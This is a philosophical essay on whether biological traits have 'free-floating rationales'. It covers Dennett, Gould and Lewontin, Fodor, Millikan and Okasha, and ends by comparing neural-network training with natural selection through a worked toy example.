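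An animal can fail such a test even though it represents the reason. Dickinson and a colleague studied rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar solution when hungry. When the rats were thirsty instead, they changed how much they pressed only if they had previously had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the other rats were pressing out of habit, when they had never learned what the solution was worth to a thirsty rat. An animal can also pass without representing the reason, if the researchers ruled out only a cruder rule than the one it follows. That is the main weakness of Ristau's experiments. A bird that wants an intruder to leave would go back to her if she hadn't followed, but so would a bird with a rule for that situation.

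A stricter test on plovers could copy the pigeon experiment. A person would walk towards the nest whenever the bird feigned injury, and back away whenever it kept still. A plover with a fixed rule should go on displaying. One that represents the display as a way to get rid of the intruder, and can learn when the display fails, should display less to this person while still displaying to others. Plovers can already tell individual people apart by how dangerous they have been, so they have the eyesight and memory the test requires. But if the birds went on displaying, the result would be ambiguous, because they might have either no represented reason or an inherited one that experience can't change.

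## If several rationales fit, is one of them right?

Biologists usually look for the reason for a plover's display by asking what good the display does, whether or not the plover represents that reason. This method fails if a trait has no function and spread by chance or as a by-product. It also has a problem if several descriptions of the benefit fit the animal's history equally well, because there may be nothing that makes one of them right.

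### Spandrels

Gould and Lewontin (1979) start *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* with the great dome of St Mark's in Venice. The dome rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space, or spandrel. Anyone who mounts a dome on rounded arches gets these spaces, and the artists at St Mark's made good use of them. A mosaic in the upper part of each spandrel shows an evangelist, and below him a man representing a biblical river pours water into the narrowing corner. The picture suits the space so well that a visitor might wrongly think the builders made the space to hold it.

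Gould and Lewontin think that biologists often make the visitor's mistake by dividing an animal into separate traits and assuming that selection shaped each one for some purpose. For example, a sign beside a model *Tyrannosaurus* in Boston suggested that the tiny front legs may have helped the animal get up from lying down. Gould and Lewontin don't doubt that it used its front legs for something. But its ancestors had longer ones, and the legs may have shrunk only because their growth was linked to the growth of the head and hind legs, which were getting bigger.

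A trait can lack a rationale for other reasons too. In a small population, genetic drift can spread even a slightly harmful trait. An animal's surroundings can also shape it directly. Many corals suit the local currents partly because the currents moulded them as they grew, and genetically identical members of one colony can take different shapes in different spots.

Some mites, flies and beetles breed while they are still larvae. They feed on fungi that are plentiful but soon gone, so selection favoured breeding quickly, and the larval body is a by-product of breeding so young. Gould and Lewontin therefore say it would be foolish to ask what advantage a breeding female gets from having a larva's body.

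Claims about by-products also need evidence, which breeding experiments can sometimes supply. Among adults of a warm-blooded species, brain weight typically rises with body weight to a power between 0.2 and 0.4, so an animal twice as heavy as another has a brain only about 15% to 32% heavier. Gould once tried to explain this relationship as an adaptation, but the biologist Russell Lande then used experiments on mice to show that selection on body size alone produces a power of 0.35, or a brain about 27% heavier for twice the body weight. If so, the relationship is a by-product of selection on body size and needs no rationale of its own.

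### When an explanation fails

Gould and Lewontin also complain that when an adaptive explanation fails, biologists usually look for another one. Their main example is David Barash's study of two pairs of mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near each nest while the real male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, less often, their mates. They attacked both less the next two times. Barash reasoned that males should be most aggressive before the eggs are laid, because a rival threatens their paternity only then.

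But the males might have calmed down because they recognised the dummy. Gould and Lewontin point out that Barash could have checked this by showing the dummy to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. Other researchers later repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and found that the males never attacked their mates after inspecting the dummy. They suggested that replacement females might be scarce in this species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another. Gould and Lewontin question the value of a theory that "cannot fail in careful study".

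Dennett replied to them in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, the 1983 article that introduced free-floating rationales. He thought they had identified the pitfalls of careless adaptationist thinking but hadn't found a fundamental objection to adaptationism. He compared their arguments to Skinner's against explaining behaviour by mental states. In both cases, he thought, a guess about reasons can be a good way to decide what to test next.

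The bluebird example supports Dennett on this point, because the test that Gould and Lewontin proposed could have refuted Barash's hypothesis. Their story about fingerprints supports him too. The philosopher Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton that the ridges must exist to protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands, which he assumed lay between the ridges. Galton answered that the argument was beautiful and deserved to be true, but that the openings are on top of the ridges. Gould and Lewontin meant the story as a warning against starting from purposes, but it also shows how easily a fact can refute a specific claim about purpose.

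Testing specific claims about a trait's purpose doesn't test the assumption that it has one. When de Framond and colleagues found the opposite of four of their predictions about the broken-wing display, nobody concluded that the display had no purpose, which was reasonable given the other evidence that it has one. Without such evidence, a biologist has to treat "it has no purpose" as a hypothesis and work out what it predicts.

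The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher studied a pattern of slanting lines that many clams and other shellfish have, as ribs, grooves or colours, and argued that it usually does nothing. Some clams with coloured lines, for example, live buried in sediment, where nothing can see them. But one flattened clam has translucent patches in this pattern, which act as windows for the algae living inside it. Seilacher also expected the pattern to vary widely where it is useless and much less where selection maintains it. It does vary much less in one species whose coloured lines match the branches it lives on.

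Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the 1979 paper attacked the idea that natural selection accounts for everything about the form of organisms, not natural selection itself, "which obviously happens". Dennett could agree with that. He and Gould disagree about how much evidence biologists need before they assume that a trait is for something.

### Flies or black dots?

Even when selection clearly favoured a behaviour, it can be hard to say exactly what for. Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at other small, dark, moving things, including lead pellets. Is the snapping for catching flies, for catching small dark things, or for catching food? In a pond where every small dark moving thing is a fly, a frog that catches one of these catches all three. (Similar trouble arises when two features always occur together in the data used to train a neural network.)

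Okasha discusses a similar case from Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Wright said the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, which researchers can check with artificial lamps, but that its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha replies that light is the main cue for the movement, but the benefit is probably that the plankton avoid predators. The cue and the benefit normally go together, so just watching the plankton wouldn't reveal which of them the movement is for.

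Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, argues that in such cases there is nothing to find out. His argument has six steps:

1. If two traits always occur together, selection of one is also selection of the other. Where all the black dots are flies, the frogs that snap at flies are the same frogs that snap at black dots.
2. To say that selection was *for* one trait and not the other is to say what would have happened if the two had come apart.
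3. Only two things could make such a claim true: the intentions of an agent that does the selecting, or laws about which traits win.
4. Natural selection involves no such agent.
5. There are almost certainly no such laws.
6. So there is no fact about which of the two traits selection was for.

Fodor explains the fourth step with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The ones that fetch the best prices also happen to have elaborate roots. She selects for price, not roots, because price is what she has in mind. But natural selection has nothing in mind, even if we call it "Mother Nature".

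Fodor supports the fifth step by pointing out how much a trait's value depends on circumstances. Being green hides an animal only if its background is green. Some animals thrive because they are large and others because they are small, so there is no law that being large helps or hurts. He compares evolutionary success with getting rich. We can explain how Genghis Khan got rich and how Andrew Carnegie did, but no general theory of getting rich covers both.

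Fodor accepts that species evolved from common ancestors. He also thinks many adaptive explanations are good, provided we treat them as history, like the claim that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for cavalry. But he thinks we have to give up the idea of selection for a trait. Without it, there would be no free-floating rationales, since nothing would distinguish the reason for a trait from whatever happened to accompany it.

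### Causes without laws of selection

The third step is the weakest. Fodor was willing to bet "moderate sums" that agents and laws were the only two options, but he describes another in a note to the same paper. He grants there that in a version of Sober's sorting toy, the device's mechanism determines which property of the objects lets them through. That requires neither an agent nor a law of selection. Fodor objects that competition plays no part in the device, which would work the same way with a single object in it. But a frog's stomach would also work the same way if there were only one frog. Competition only makes the frogs that eat better leave more offspring than the others.

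Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 small dark things pass a frog each day. A fly provides 10 units of energy, a pellet provides none, and each snap uses 1 unit. One type of frog snaps at everything. The other snaps only at flies, but the extra brain tissue it needs to tell flies from pellets uses 20 units a day.

| What passes the frog each day | Energy gained by snapping at everything | Energy gained by snapping only at flies |
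|---|---|---|
| 100 flies | 900 | 880 |
| 5 flies and 95 pellets | −50 | 25 |

In the pond with no pellets, both types catch the same things, but the frogs that snap at everything do better because their brains use less energy. If pellets replaced most of the flies, the other type would do better. We can work out both results from facts about food and energy, without any general law about snapping at black dots. The calculation also shows that snapping benefits the frogs because flies contain energy, not because flies are dark.

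Fodor later repeated his argument in a book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, rejects its premise that selection can't be for only one of two perfectly correlated traits. When two traits always occur together but only one helps the animal reproduce, selection is for that one. Fodor's own example shows this. The mud at Waterloo was presumably brown as well as soft, but only its softness stopped the cavalry, and we don't need a law about battles to know that.

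Fodor came to accept that experiments could separate such traits, but he faulted the theory of natural selection for not separating them by itself. That is a much weaker complaint. A doctor can't tell from the germ theory of disease alone which germ made a patient ill, but needing to run a test is no reason to doubt the theory.

### Two answers about the frog

Sober's reply rules out properties that did nothing for the frog. Swallows also eat flies, for example, but that isn't why eating flies helps frogs. The reply leaves both darkness and food as candidates, because both contributed to the frog's success. The fly's dark, moving shape made the frog snap, and its nutrients kept the frog alive.

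Neander and Millikan both think that what the signal from the frog's eye represents depends on the signal's function, but they identify that function differently. Neander looks at what the mechanism in the eye has the function of responding to, which is small, dark, moving things. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet is unlucky but hasn't misperceived anything, since the pellet is small, dark and moving. The frog would be in error if, for example, damage to its eye made it snap at something large and still.

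In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) looks at what the rest of the frog needs when it uses the signal. Once the tongue is moving, the target's darkness no longer helps the frog survive and breed, so the signal means something closer to "food here" rather than "black speck", and it is false when the target is a pellet. This reading explains why snapping at pellets seems like a mistake, but it gives the signal a content that the frog's eye can't distinguish from many others.

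The two views disagree less about what the snapping is for. Snapping spread because it put food in earlier frogs' stomachs. It also put dark things there, but that didn't help the frogs. Neander can accept this and still hold that the signal represents something small and dark. The rationale for the snapping is therefore to get food, whichever view of the signal is right.

"Food" is still rather vague. Millikan asks whether the frog succeeded because of a fly, nutrition, or particular protein molecules, and thinks no principle could settle how general the description should be. A general description has the advantage of covering new cases. For example, she says her own digestive system was designed to digest chocolate mousse, among other things, though there was never separate selection for that.

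Selection can also pull a trait in two directions. Millikan's example is the peacock's tail, whose size and shape are supposedly a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. A sense organ might likewise carry two slightly different kinds of information for two uses, which would make its signal ambiguous. But she thinks these problems are local, so not knowing whether to say "fly" or "protein" doesn't make it less clear that the frog's heart is for pumping blood.

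Dennett is more relaxed about such gaps. His example is a vending machine's counterfeit-coin detector. He says there is no deep fact about which of its rejections are errors, because that depends on what the machine's users want from it. For frogs, evolutionary history takes the place of the users. As *Natural teleology and logic* explains his view, the history of selection, not anything in the frog's nerves, makes snapping at a pellet a mistake. But Dennett doesn't expect history to settle every such question, and he doesn't think we need it to.

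Indeterminacy is harmless only as long as the competing descriptions agree about what succeeds and why. The choice between "food" and "nutrition" is harmless, since a biologist who prefers either word will expect a frog to starve on pellets. The choice between "flies" and "food" would matter if the pond also had beetles. Someone who says that snapping is for catching flies would have to count eating a beetle as a failure or a lucky accident, even if the beetle fed the frog just as well and the frog's ancestors had eaten beetles too.

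### What experiments can settle

Researchers can find out what makes a frog snap by showing it things that differ in only one way, such as pale flies and dark ones, or moving pellets and still ones. They can find out what benefits frogs by feeding them different diets. With plankton, they could keep the oxygen the same at every depth and see whether those that move between depths still survive better when there are predators in the water. If they do, and the advantage disappears without predators, oxygen isn't the reason.

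Such experiments can separate properties that always occurred together in the past. If flies were the only small dark things ancestral frogs met, nobody could tell from those meals alone whether the frogs benefited from the flies' darkness or their nutrition. But if digestion has changed little since then, researchers can find out by feeding pellets to living frogs.

Experiments can't settle which step in a chain of causes is "the" function. Suppose plankton escape predators by reaching dark water. Okasha points out that if a later step in such a chain is beneficial, so is the earlier step that leads to it, and that choosing one as the function is partly a matter of convention. Neander and Millikan could agree about the result of every experiment on frogs and still disagree about what the frog's signal represents. We would need an argument about what representation is to decide between them.

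Other questions are hard because the evidence is gone. Fodor asks whether mammals outlasted the dinosaurs because they were small or because they could tolerate a wider range of temperatures. He tells a plausible story for each, and nobody can repeat the events to test them. But as Millikan says, unclear evidence about history doesn't make the history itself unclear.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with Dennett that if no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes, we shouldn't insist that one of them must be right. This seems to conflict with the previous point, but the two are compatible if Bennett means all the evidence there could ever be, not just what survives. A complete record of every ancestral frog's life, including what it ate and how its body used the food, would show whether beetles had fed those frogs as well as flies did,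 but not whether to describe the benefit as "food" or "nutrition". A similar record for gazelles would show whether predators gave up because a stotting gazelle had seen them or because it looked hard to catch, so that dispute is about a fact, even if biologists never establish it.

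## Are rationales found in nature or projected onto it?

Biologists may agree about everything a display did for a bird's ancestors and still disagree about whether to call that a reason for the display. Dennett thinks biologists discover such reasons in nature. His critics reply that the word "reason" adds nothing, that reasons have no place in physics, or that talking about them misleads biologists.

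### When is a pattern real?

Dennett's defence relies on an argument about beliefs. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) examines whether beliefs really exist, using pictures made of dots. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. A computer program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which makes five black bars, but it also changed some of the dots at random.

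You can send an exact copy of a 900-dot picture of black and white bars by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by sending the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

The saving depends on how many dots break the rule. If a fraction *p* of them do, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about

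900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits

The table adds 50 bits for the rule itself, an invented figure. The last column shows how often someone would be right if they always bet that the next dot fits the bars.

| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the rule and exceptions | Bets won |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 123 | 99% |
| 10% | 472 | 90% |
| 25% | 780 | 75% |
| 33% | 873 | 67% |
| 50% | 950 | 50% |

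When a third of the dots are wrong, using the rule still makes the description slightly shorter than the plain list, and betting on the rule still makes money. When half are wrong, the description is longer than the plain list, and betting on bars is no better than tossing a coin. No pattern is left to find, even though the same program printed the picture. Dennett uses betting to explain what is wrong with astrology. Its followers see elaborate patterns in events, but while some people have got rich by selling those patterns to others, nobody has got rich by betting on them.

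A simple but imperfect description can be useful even when a perfect one exists. In the Game of Life, a grid of squares changes step by step, and each square turns on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of a few trillion of these squares. Applying the rule would predict every square perfectly, but it would take an enormous amount of calculation. An observer who realised the squares were playing chess could instead look for White's best move and predict that White will play it. That prediction would sometimes be wrong, but the observer could make it in their head. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same way, as patterns that make people's behaviour much easier to predict.

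He also mentions regularities that exist because selection preserves them. These are rules a good designer would have chosen, and evolving systems tend to arrive at them without representing them. A bird's wing, for example, conforms to aerodynamic principles, although nothing in the bird represents them. Free-floating rationales are supposed to be regularities of this kind.

But the test for real patterns assesses descriptions, whereas a rationale has to explain how a trait came about. Dennett's own pictures show the difference. He made a second set by scattering black dots more thickly around five centres, then repeatedly choosing three dots in a column and giving them all the colour of the majority, which also produces bars. He says it can be reasonable to ignore how the bars arose and describe both sets in the same way. That is fine for prediction, but not for identifying rationales.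 The same description would fit both of the invented cuckoo populations, but ejection has a rationale only in the one where selection spread it.

A defender of rationales can reply that the data should include more than the behaviour. A good account of eye spots also covers which moths lack them, what hunts those moths and which variants died out. If one short account of the benefit fits all of this, it summarises far more data than a film of one moth contains. The test for real patterns can therefore support a rationale, but only if biologists apply it to evolutionary history and to comparisons between species.

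Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program can work out the interpretation. Someone could interpret the movements of leaves in the wind as a game of chess, but that interpretation would fail the test because it would need many special rules, and those rules would supply all the chess.

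### Does the word add anything?

Benzon (2015), in *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”*, accepts that biologists find real patterns, but thinks that "free-floating rationale" is just "an elaborate name for the pattern" and that using the term doesn't make anything more predictable. For Benzon, the advantages and disadvantages of feigning injury already explain why plovers do it, so there is nothing left for a rationale to explain.

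He also explains that talk of reasons seems so helpful because people can apply the mental abilities they use with one another to other problems. He compares this with an old technique for memorising speeches, in which the speaker imagines walking through a temple and leaving each point in a different place. The technique works because people are good at finding their way around, not because a speech resembles a temple. He also cites experiments in which a logic puzzle became easier when presented as a problem about relations between people. Writing a soliloquy for a plover might help a biologist in the same way, whether or not the bird has anything like a thought.

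This is a good reason not to infer that a rationale is real just because it is useful to think about. Benzon is also right that a rationale isn't something extra, so a complete record of what happened to ancestral plovers wouldn't need a separate entry for it.

But "the pattern" could mean either that plovers flutter about when a predator comes near the nest or that fluttering spread because it drew predators away. Someone could know the first and be wrong about the second. The term "rationale" refers to the second, which is one kind of explanation of the behaviour, and Benzon could do without the term only by giving that explanation in full.

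### Is there room for purposes in a physical world?

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg agrees with Dennett about physics and natural selection, but thinks there are no purposes at all. In a 2013 essay quoted by Veit, he argues that physics has ruled out purposes in the physical world since Newton, and that if the physical facts fix all the other facts, there are no purposes in biology, human affairs or human thought either. He thinks evolution has made people conspiracy theorists, who see plots everywhere and aren't satisfied with an explanation that lacks one.

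Rosenberg and Dennett discussed this in letters in 2020. Rosenberg asked how natural selection could turn reasons into causes. He could see how people represent reasons, because they put them into words, but not how nature could have represented them before there were people. Dennett answered that nature never represented reasons and didn't need to: "Reasons don't have to be representations; representations of reasons do." Bears have a good reason to hibernate, but they don't represent it. People do represent reasons, and these representations have effects, as when one person argues another out of a plan.

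On this answer, the bear's reason for hibernating is a past benefit that explains the trait, not a cause at work inside the bear. Bears hibernate today partly because earlier bears that hibernated survived the winter and left descendants. That is an ordinary chain of causes, and nothing in physics rules it out. If the physical facts fix all the facts, they also fix which bears starved and why. To conclude that hibernation has no purpose, Rosenberg needs the further premise that a purpose must be more than a past benefit that explains the trait.

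Whether we accept that premise depends partly on what we want "purpose" to mean. Darwin got rid of purpose if the word must keep the meaning it had when people assumed that animals had a designer, but he explained it if we are willing to revise that meaning. Veit thinks the debate is largely about this choice between analysing an old concept and building a more useful one. Rosenberg denies that the difference is only one of emphasis.

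Rosenberg's argument applies to human reasons as much as to those of plovers. If it succeeds, people have no purposes, and Rosenberg had none in writing to Dennett. He accepts this conclusion, so it doesn't refute him, but his argument gives no more reason to doubt free-floating rationales than to doubt human purposes. Anyone who thinks people are physical and have purposes has already rejected some step in it.

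### Agents with agendas

Godfrey-Smith's objection is about how biologists think and doesn't depend on whether purposes exist. His 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* calls the habit of treating evolution as a contest between agents with goals and strategies "something of a trap". He grants that the habit is sometimes useful, but finds it almost addictive. People who have explained an outcome by an agenda become reluctant to accept any other kind of explanation, so when one agenda fails to explain it, they propose another. Godfrey-Smith calls this "Darwinian paranoia", a term he took from a 2004 book by Richard Francis.

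In a passage included in *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013), Godfrey-Smith describes two kinds of story that people find especially compelling. The first, found in many religions, involves a large, kindly agent who intends everything for the best. The second involves small hidden agents whose plans conflict with ours, such as demons, the parts of the mind in Freud's theory, and selfish genes.

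People readily see agents where there are none. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944) showed adults an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a large square. Veit reports that both adults and children attribute intentions and goals to the shapes. The filmmakers may well have had reasons for the movements, but the shapes didn't. The experiment shows that a strong impression of purpose is not good evidence that the thing we are watching has a purpose. It doesn't show that such impressions are usually wrong, since the same habit works well when we apply it to other people.

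Godfrey-Smith recommends reasoning that doesn't need agents. A biologist describes a population, supposes a mutation appears in it, and works out what would happen to the mutation. The calculation about egg-ejecting cuckoos is an example.

Godfrey-Smith later replied to his critics that he objected only to the idea that evolution itself is a contest between agents, and not to selection or adaptation. A free-floating rationale doesn't have to involve that idea. For example, "The display is for luring predators away" can be short for a claim about which birds left more young, and why.

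### Do agendas mislead biologists?

Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) reviewed Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* under the same title. Dennett praised the book highly, but said that Godfrey-Smith's strong disapproval of thinking about agents had led him to expect "a parade of Bad Examples", in which such thinking had sent biologists on fruitless searches or blinded them to a simpler truth. He found none. He also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith used the language of agents himself, for example in describing ways of "dealing with this problem" when members of a group reproduce independently.

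Veit tries to supply the missing examples. His main one is an experiment by Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2014) on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which began with 140 beakers of broth. The ancestral cells float separately. Mutants that make a glue soon appear, and their daughter cells stay stuck to them. These mutants usually do worse than cells that float separately, because they make the glue and live crowded together. But a group of them can attach to the wall of the beaker and form a mat across the surface of the broth, where it gets more oxygen.

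Further mutations then produce cells in the mat that make no glue. These cells, which biologists call cheats, benefit from the oxygen without helping to hold the mat together. They multiply quickly, and the mat collapses.

Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr had suggested in 2010 that such cells could also save the group. A mat can't easily spread to a new place, but cells without glue can leave it and might start new mats elsewhere. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this by comparing a life cycle in which groups reproduced through the cheats with one in which the researchers removed the cheats. The groups with cheats in their life cycle achieved higher fitness.

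Veit argues that the word "cheat" made this result hard to foresee, because it suggests that the cells can only be bad for the group. The idea seems simple in hindsight, but the fact that nobody thought of it earlier is weak evidence that the word got in the way. Rainey and Kerr called their own article *Cheats as first propagules* (a propagule is something that breaks off and grows into a new individual), so the word didn't stop them. Nobody has compared biologists who use such words with biologists who don't.

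Veit asks whether the mistake was to call these cells cheats or to think about agents at all. The label seems more to blame, because it reflects the interests of one mat during its short life. Someone who thought about a series of mats, and asked what a mat would do if it wanted descendants, would probably have looked for cells that could leave. This reasoning also treats the mat as an agent, and it suggests the right hypothesis.

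Still, biologists can't tell which agent to imagine until they know what reproduces and how. Veit thinks that talk of agents works when biologists already know this, and that it then adds little beyond a neat summary. This is too harsh, since a guess about an agent can lead to a good experiment even if the guess is wrong. But Veit is right that the justification for the final explanation comes from facts about what reproduces and how.

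The glueless cells could gain a new rationale when the way mats reproduced changed, even if the cells kept doing the same thing, so neither "cheat" nor "propagule" is enough to give their rationale. They first multiplied in a mat because they didn't use resources to make glue. Founding new mats could become part of the reason for them only after mats that produced such cells had left more descendants than mats that didn't.

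Veit's other example comes from the biologist Corina Tarnita. When the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, its cells gather into structures called fruiting bodies, where only some survive as spores. One mutant couldn't produce working spores by itself and had to exploit normal cells. In laboratory populations it destroyed the cooperation it depended on, but then mutated into a new type that no longer needed the others and came to dominate them. Biologists had mostly used models with two strategies, cooperating and cheating, which don't allow for new strategies like this one.

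Tarnita recommends the terms "producers" and "non-producers", which are less likely to suggest that one type is always harmful. But a model with only these two types would also have missed the new mutant. The main fault in this case was that the models allowed too few possibilities.

### Whose purpose does a trait serve?

Okasha doesn't think the choice between fact and projection has a single answer for the whole of biology. He distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals:

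| Context | Example | Okasha's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Life processes in general | A tadpole develops towards the form of a frog | Possibly just projection, unless these processes share some inner mechanism |
| Explaining behaviour by an animal's own beliefs and desires | A scrub jay hides food where other birds can't see because it wants to keep it | Probably true of some animals and a mistake about others |
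| Treating an animal as an agent in an evolutionary explanation | Swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold | Not literally true, but useful if the animal's traits serve a single purpose |

Biologists and philosophers have called embryos, the control of body temperature, migration and people writing articles "goal-directed". Attempts to define the term by behaviour, as reaching the same end by different routes and despite disturbances, face counterexamples. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. A process can also have a goal it never reaches, as when a salmon heads for a home stream that has dried up.

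Okasha also points out that learning how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds its stream. Perhaps these processes are alike only in reminding us of someone trying to do something, in which case we have projected the goals onto them.

He thinks the best hope of showing that the goals are objective is to find, in every system, an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. The system might, for example, compare this state with its present condition and adjust that condition. Some animal behaviour works like this, but it is more controversial to say that a tadpole's genes represent a frog.

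This would establish a represented reason, which is more than a free-floating rationale needs. Okasha's doubts about goals therefore don't count against free-floating rationales.

Okasha's main condition for treating an animal as an agent in evolutionary explanations is what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that the animal's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its own fitness. He gives examples where this condition is only partly met, such as an ant infected with a certain liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs this to happen to complete its life cycle, so the climbing benefits the fluke, even though the ant still forages for its own benefit.

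Conflict can also arise between an animal's own genes. Some males of the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome with genes that stop them producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. These males make far fewer working sperm than others. The trait harms the fly but evolved because it benefits the X chromosome. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack it. The gene could spread, but nobody could explain the killing by saying the mouse wants more surviving young.

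Each of these traits has its own evolutionary explanation, but "this trait is for something" doesn't imply "this animal is trying to achieve it". Treating the whole animal as an agent requires unity of purpose, while a free-floating rationale doesn't, because it belongs to a trait.

Okasha thinks most organisms come close to meeting the condition, because they have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes and cells. Animals' traits mostly work together, and this is a real pattern in nature that a list of each trait's function would miss. A bacterial mat that its own cells are about to destroy doesn't fit this pattern, so asking what the mat would want may suggest a hypothesis but can't support one.

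According to Veit, Okasha thinks biologists should stop treating natural selection itself as an agent, because this encourages the mistaken idea that evolution is directed towards perfectly adapted organisms. Dennett often writes about "Mother Nature" in this way. Although he says the name refers to nobody, it still suggests a plan.

### Telling explanation from projection

It doesn't matter whether a biologist first thought of a rationale by imagining what the bird might say to itself. What matters is whether facts about the bird and its history support the idea. These disputes suggest five working criteria:

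1. The trait has a history in which its effects could influence whether it spread or persisted. A river bend doesn't, and neither do the movements of Heider and Simmel's triangles.
2. The proposed reason predicts something beyond the facts that suggested it, and could turn out to be wrong. The claim that eye spots deceive birds implies that they should be rare where only bats hunt.
3. It explains the evidence better than its rivals do, including chance and the possibility that the trait is a by-product. In the invented cuckoo population, dark feet spread exactly as fast as egg ejection did.
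4. It identifies what benefited. "Climbing grass helps it to reproduce" is true of the fluke and false of the ant.
5. It still explains the trait after someone replaces words such as "wants" and "cheat" with neutral ones. What remains should be a claim about which variants left more copies of themselves, and why.

None of these criteria tests whether the animal represents the reason, which takes experiments like those on rats and pigeons.

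The broken-wing display meets all five criteria reasonably well. The claim that gazelles stot at wild dogs to show how fit they are meets most of them, but not yet the third, because stotting might be only a by-product of good condition. Better evidence might still establish this claim. The triangles, however, fail the first criterion, and no further study of how they move could give them a reason.

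## Does training supply reasons as selection does?

Unlike Heider and Simmel's triangles, a neural network in training changes according to the effects of what it does. A program scores its output, and the score changes how the network behaves next time. Several philosophers think this is close enough to natural selection to give trained networks functions of their own. But training also differs from selection in ways that affect whether the resulting reasons are free-floating.

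### One weight, two actions

A network turns numbers that describe its input into numbers that determine its output, and its weights set how strongly each number affects the next. In supervised learning, people provide the right answer for each training example, and a program measures the network's error. For every weight, the program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. These slopes together are the gradient. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this with more examples. Language models are first trained this way, and the right answer is the next word, or part of a word, in an existing text.

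In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, and a program or a person gives it a number called the reward rather than the right answer. Training then makes the actions that received more reward more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy chooses between action A, which earns 1, and action B, which earns 0. The policy has a single weight, *w*, and picks A with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*))

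At the start *w* is 0, so *p* is 0.5. The average reward equals *p*, because only A earns a reward, and it rises with *w* at a slope of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 here. Each step raises *w* by the slope times the learning rate, which is 1, so the first step raises *w* from 0 to 0.25 and *p* to about 0.56. After 13 steps, *p* has passed 0.90.

The policy picks A more often because A earns more than B. If both earned 1, the slope would be 0 and *p* would stay at 0.5, just as ejectors stayed at 1% of the invented cuckoo population when both types had the same fitness. But nothing in the policy represents that A earns more. It consists of the number 0.25, which would be the same if A earned 5 and B earned 4.

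A training program usually can't calculate the average reward exactly, so it has to try actions and measure the reward from each. Under one common rule, trying A raises *w* by the reward times (1 − *p*), and trying B lowers it by the reward times *p*. At the start, trying A adds 0.5 and trying B changes nothing, so the average change is 0.25.

If both actions earn 1, this rule adds 0.5 after A and subtracts 0.5 after B. The average change is zero, but any particular run still moves one way or the other, and over many tries the policy may come to pick A nearly every time. It would then prefer A for no reason, like a small population in which ejection spread by drift. (Engineers can prevent this by subtracting the average reward before each update.)

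### How close is the comparison?

Ejection spread because some chicks left more descendants than others. The example has only one policy, and it leaves no descendants. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) proposes that the competitors are patterns inside the network. On this view, the random starting weights supply the variation, and gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) gives a similar account. Both accounts concern networks with far more weights than they need. A policy with one weight has no competing patterns, yet training still gave it a preference for A.

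The two actions fit the role of competitors better, because A's share of the policy's choices grows at B's expense. In the cuckoo population, the odds of ejection grew by a factor of 1.10 every generation. The odds of picking A grew by a factor of about 1.28 in the first step but only 1.10 in the thirteenth, because this kind of training slows down as one action becomes dominant.

Sober's doubt about whether selection explains an individual bird's behaviour doesn't arise for training, because training changes a single network that already exists. Different rewards would have given that network different weights, so training explains why it picks A rather than B.

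Another difference, smaller than it looks, is that mutations arise whether or not they help, whereas gradient descent calculates which changes will help. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) examines a procedure that changes a network's weights at random and keeps or rejects each change according to its effect on the error. When the changes are small enough, the procedure follows gradient descent on average. The biologist Russell Lande had already described evolution similarly, with an equation in which a population's average traits move up the gradient of fitness.

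Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, argues that ordinary gradient descent faithfully simulates evolution in an asexual population if random noise is added that matches the mutation rate and the changes in the population's variation. Adam, an optimiser (a method for turning slopes into weight changes), also needs a change to its "momentum", which carries part of each step over into the next. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) matches genes to weights and an organism's traits to the activity of the network's neurons.

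But shared mathematics doesn't establish a shared kind of reason. The 2020 result follows from equations for a particle moving under an outside force, and nobody thinks such a particle settles in a dip for a purpose. The cuckoo lineage and the policy differ from the particle in that they do things, and the results affect whether they keep doing them.

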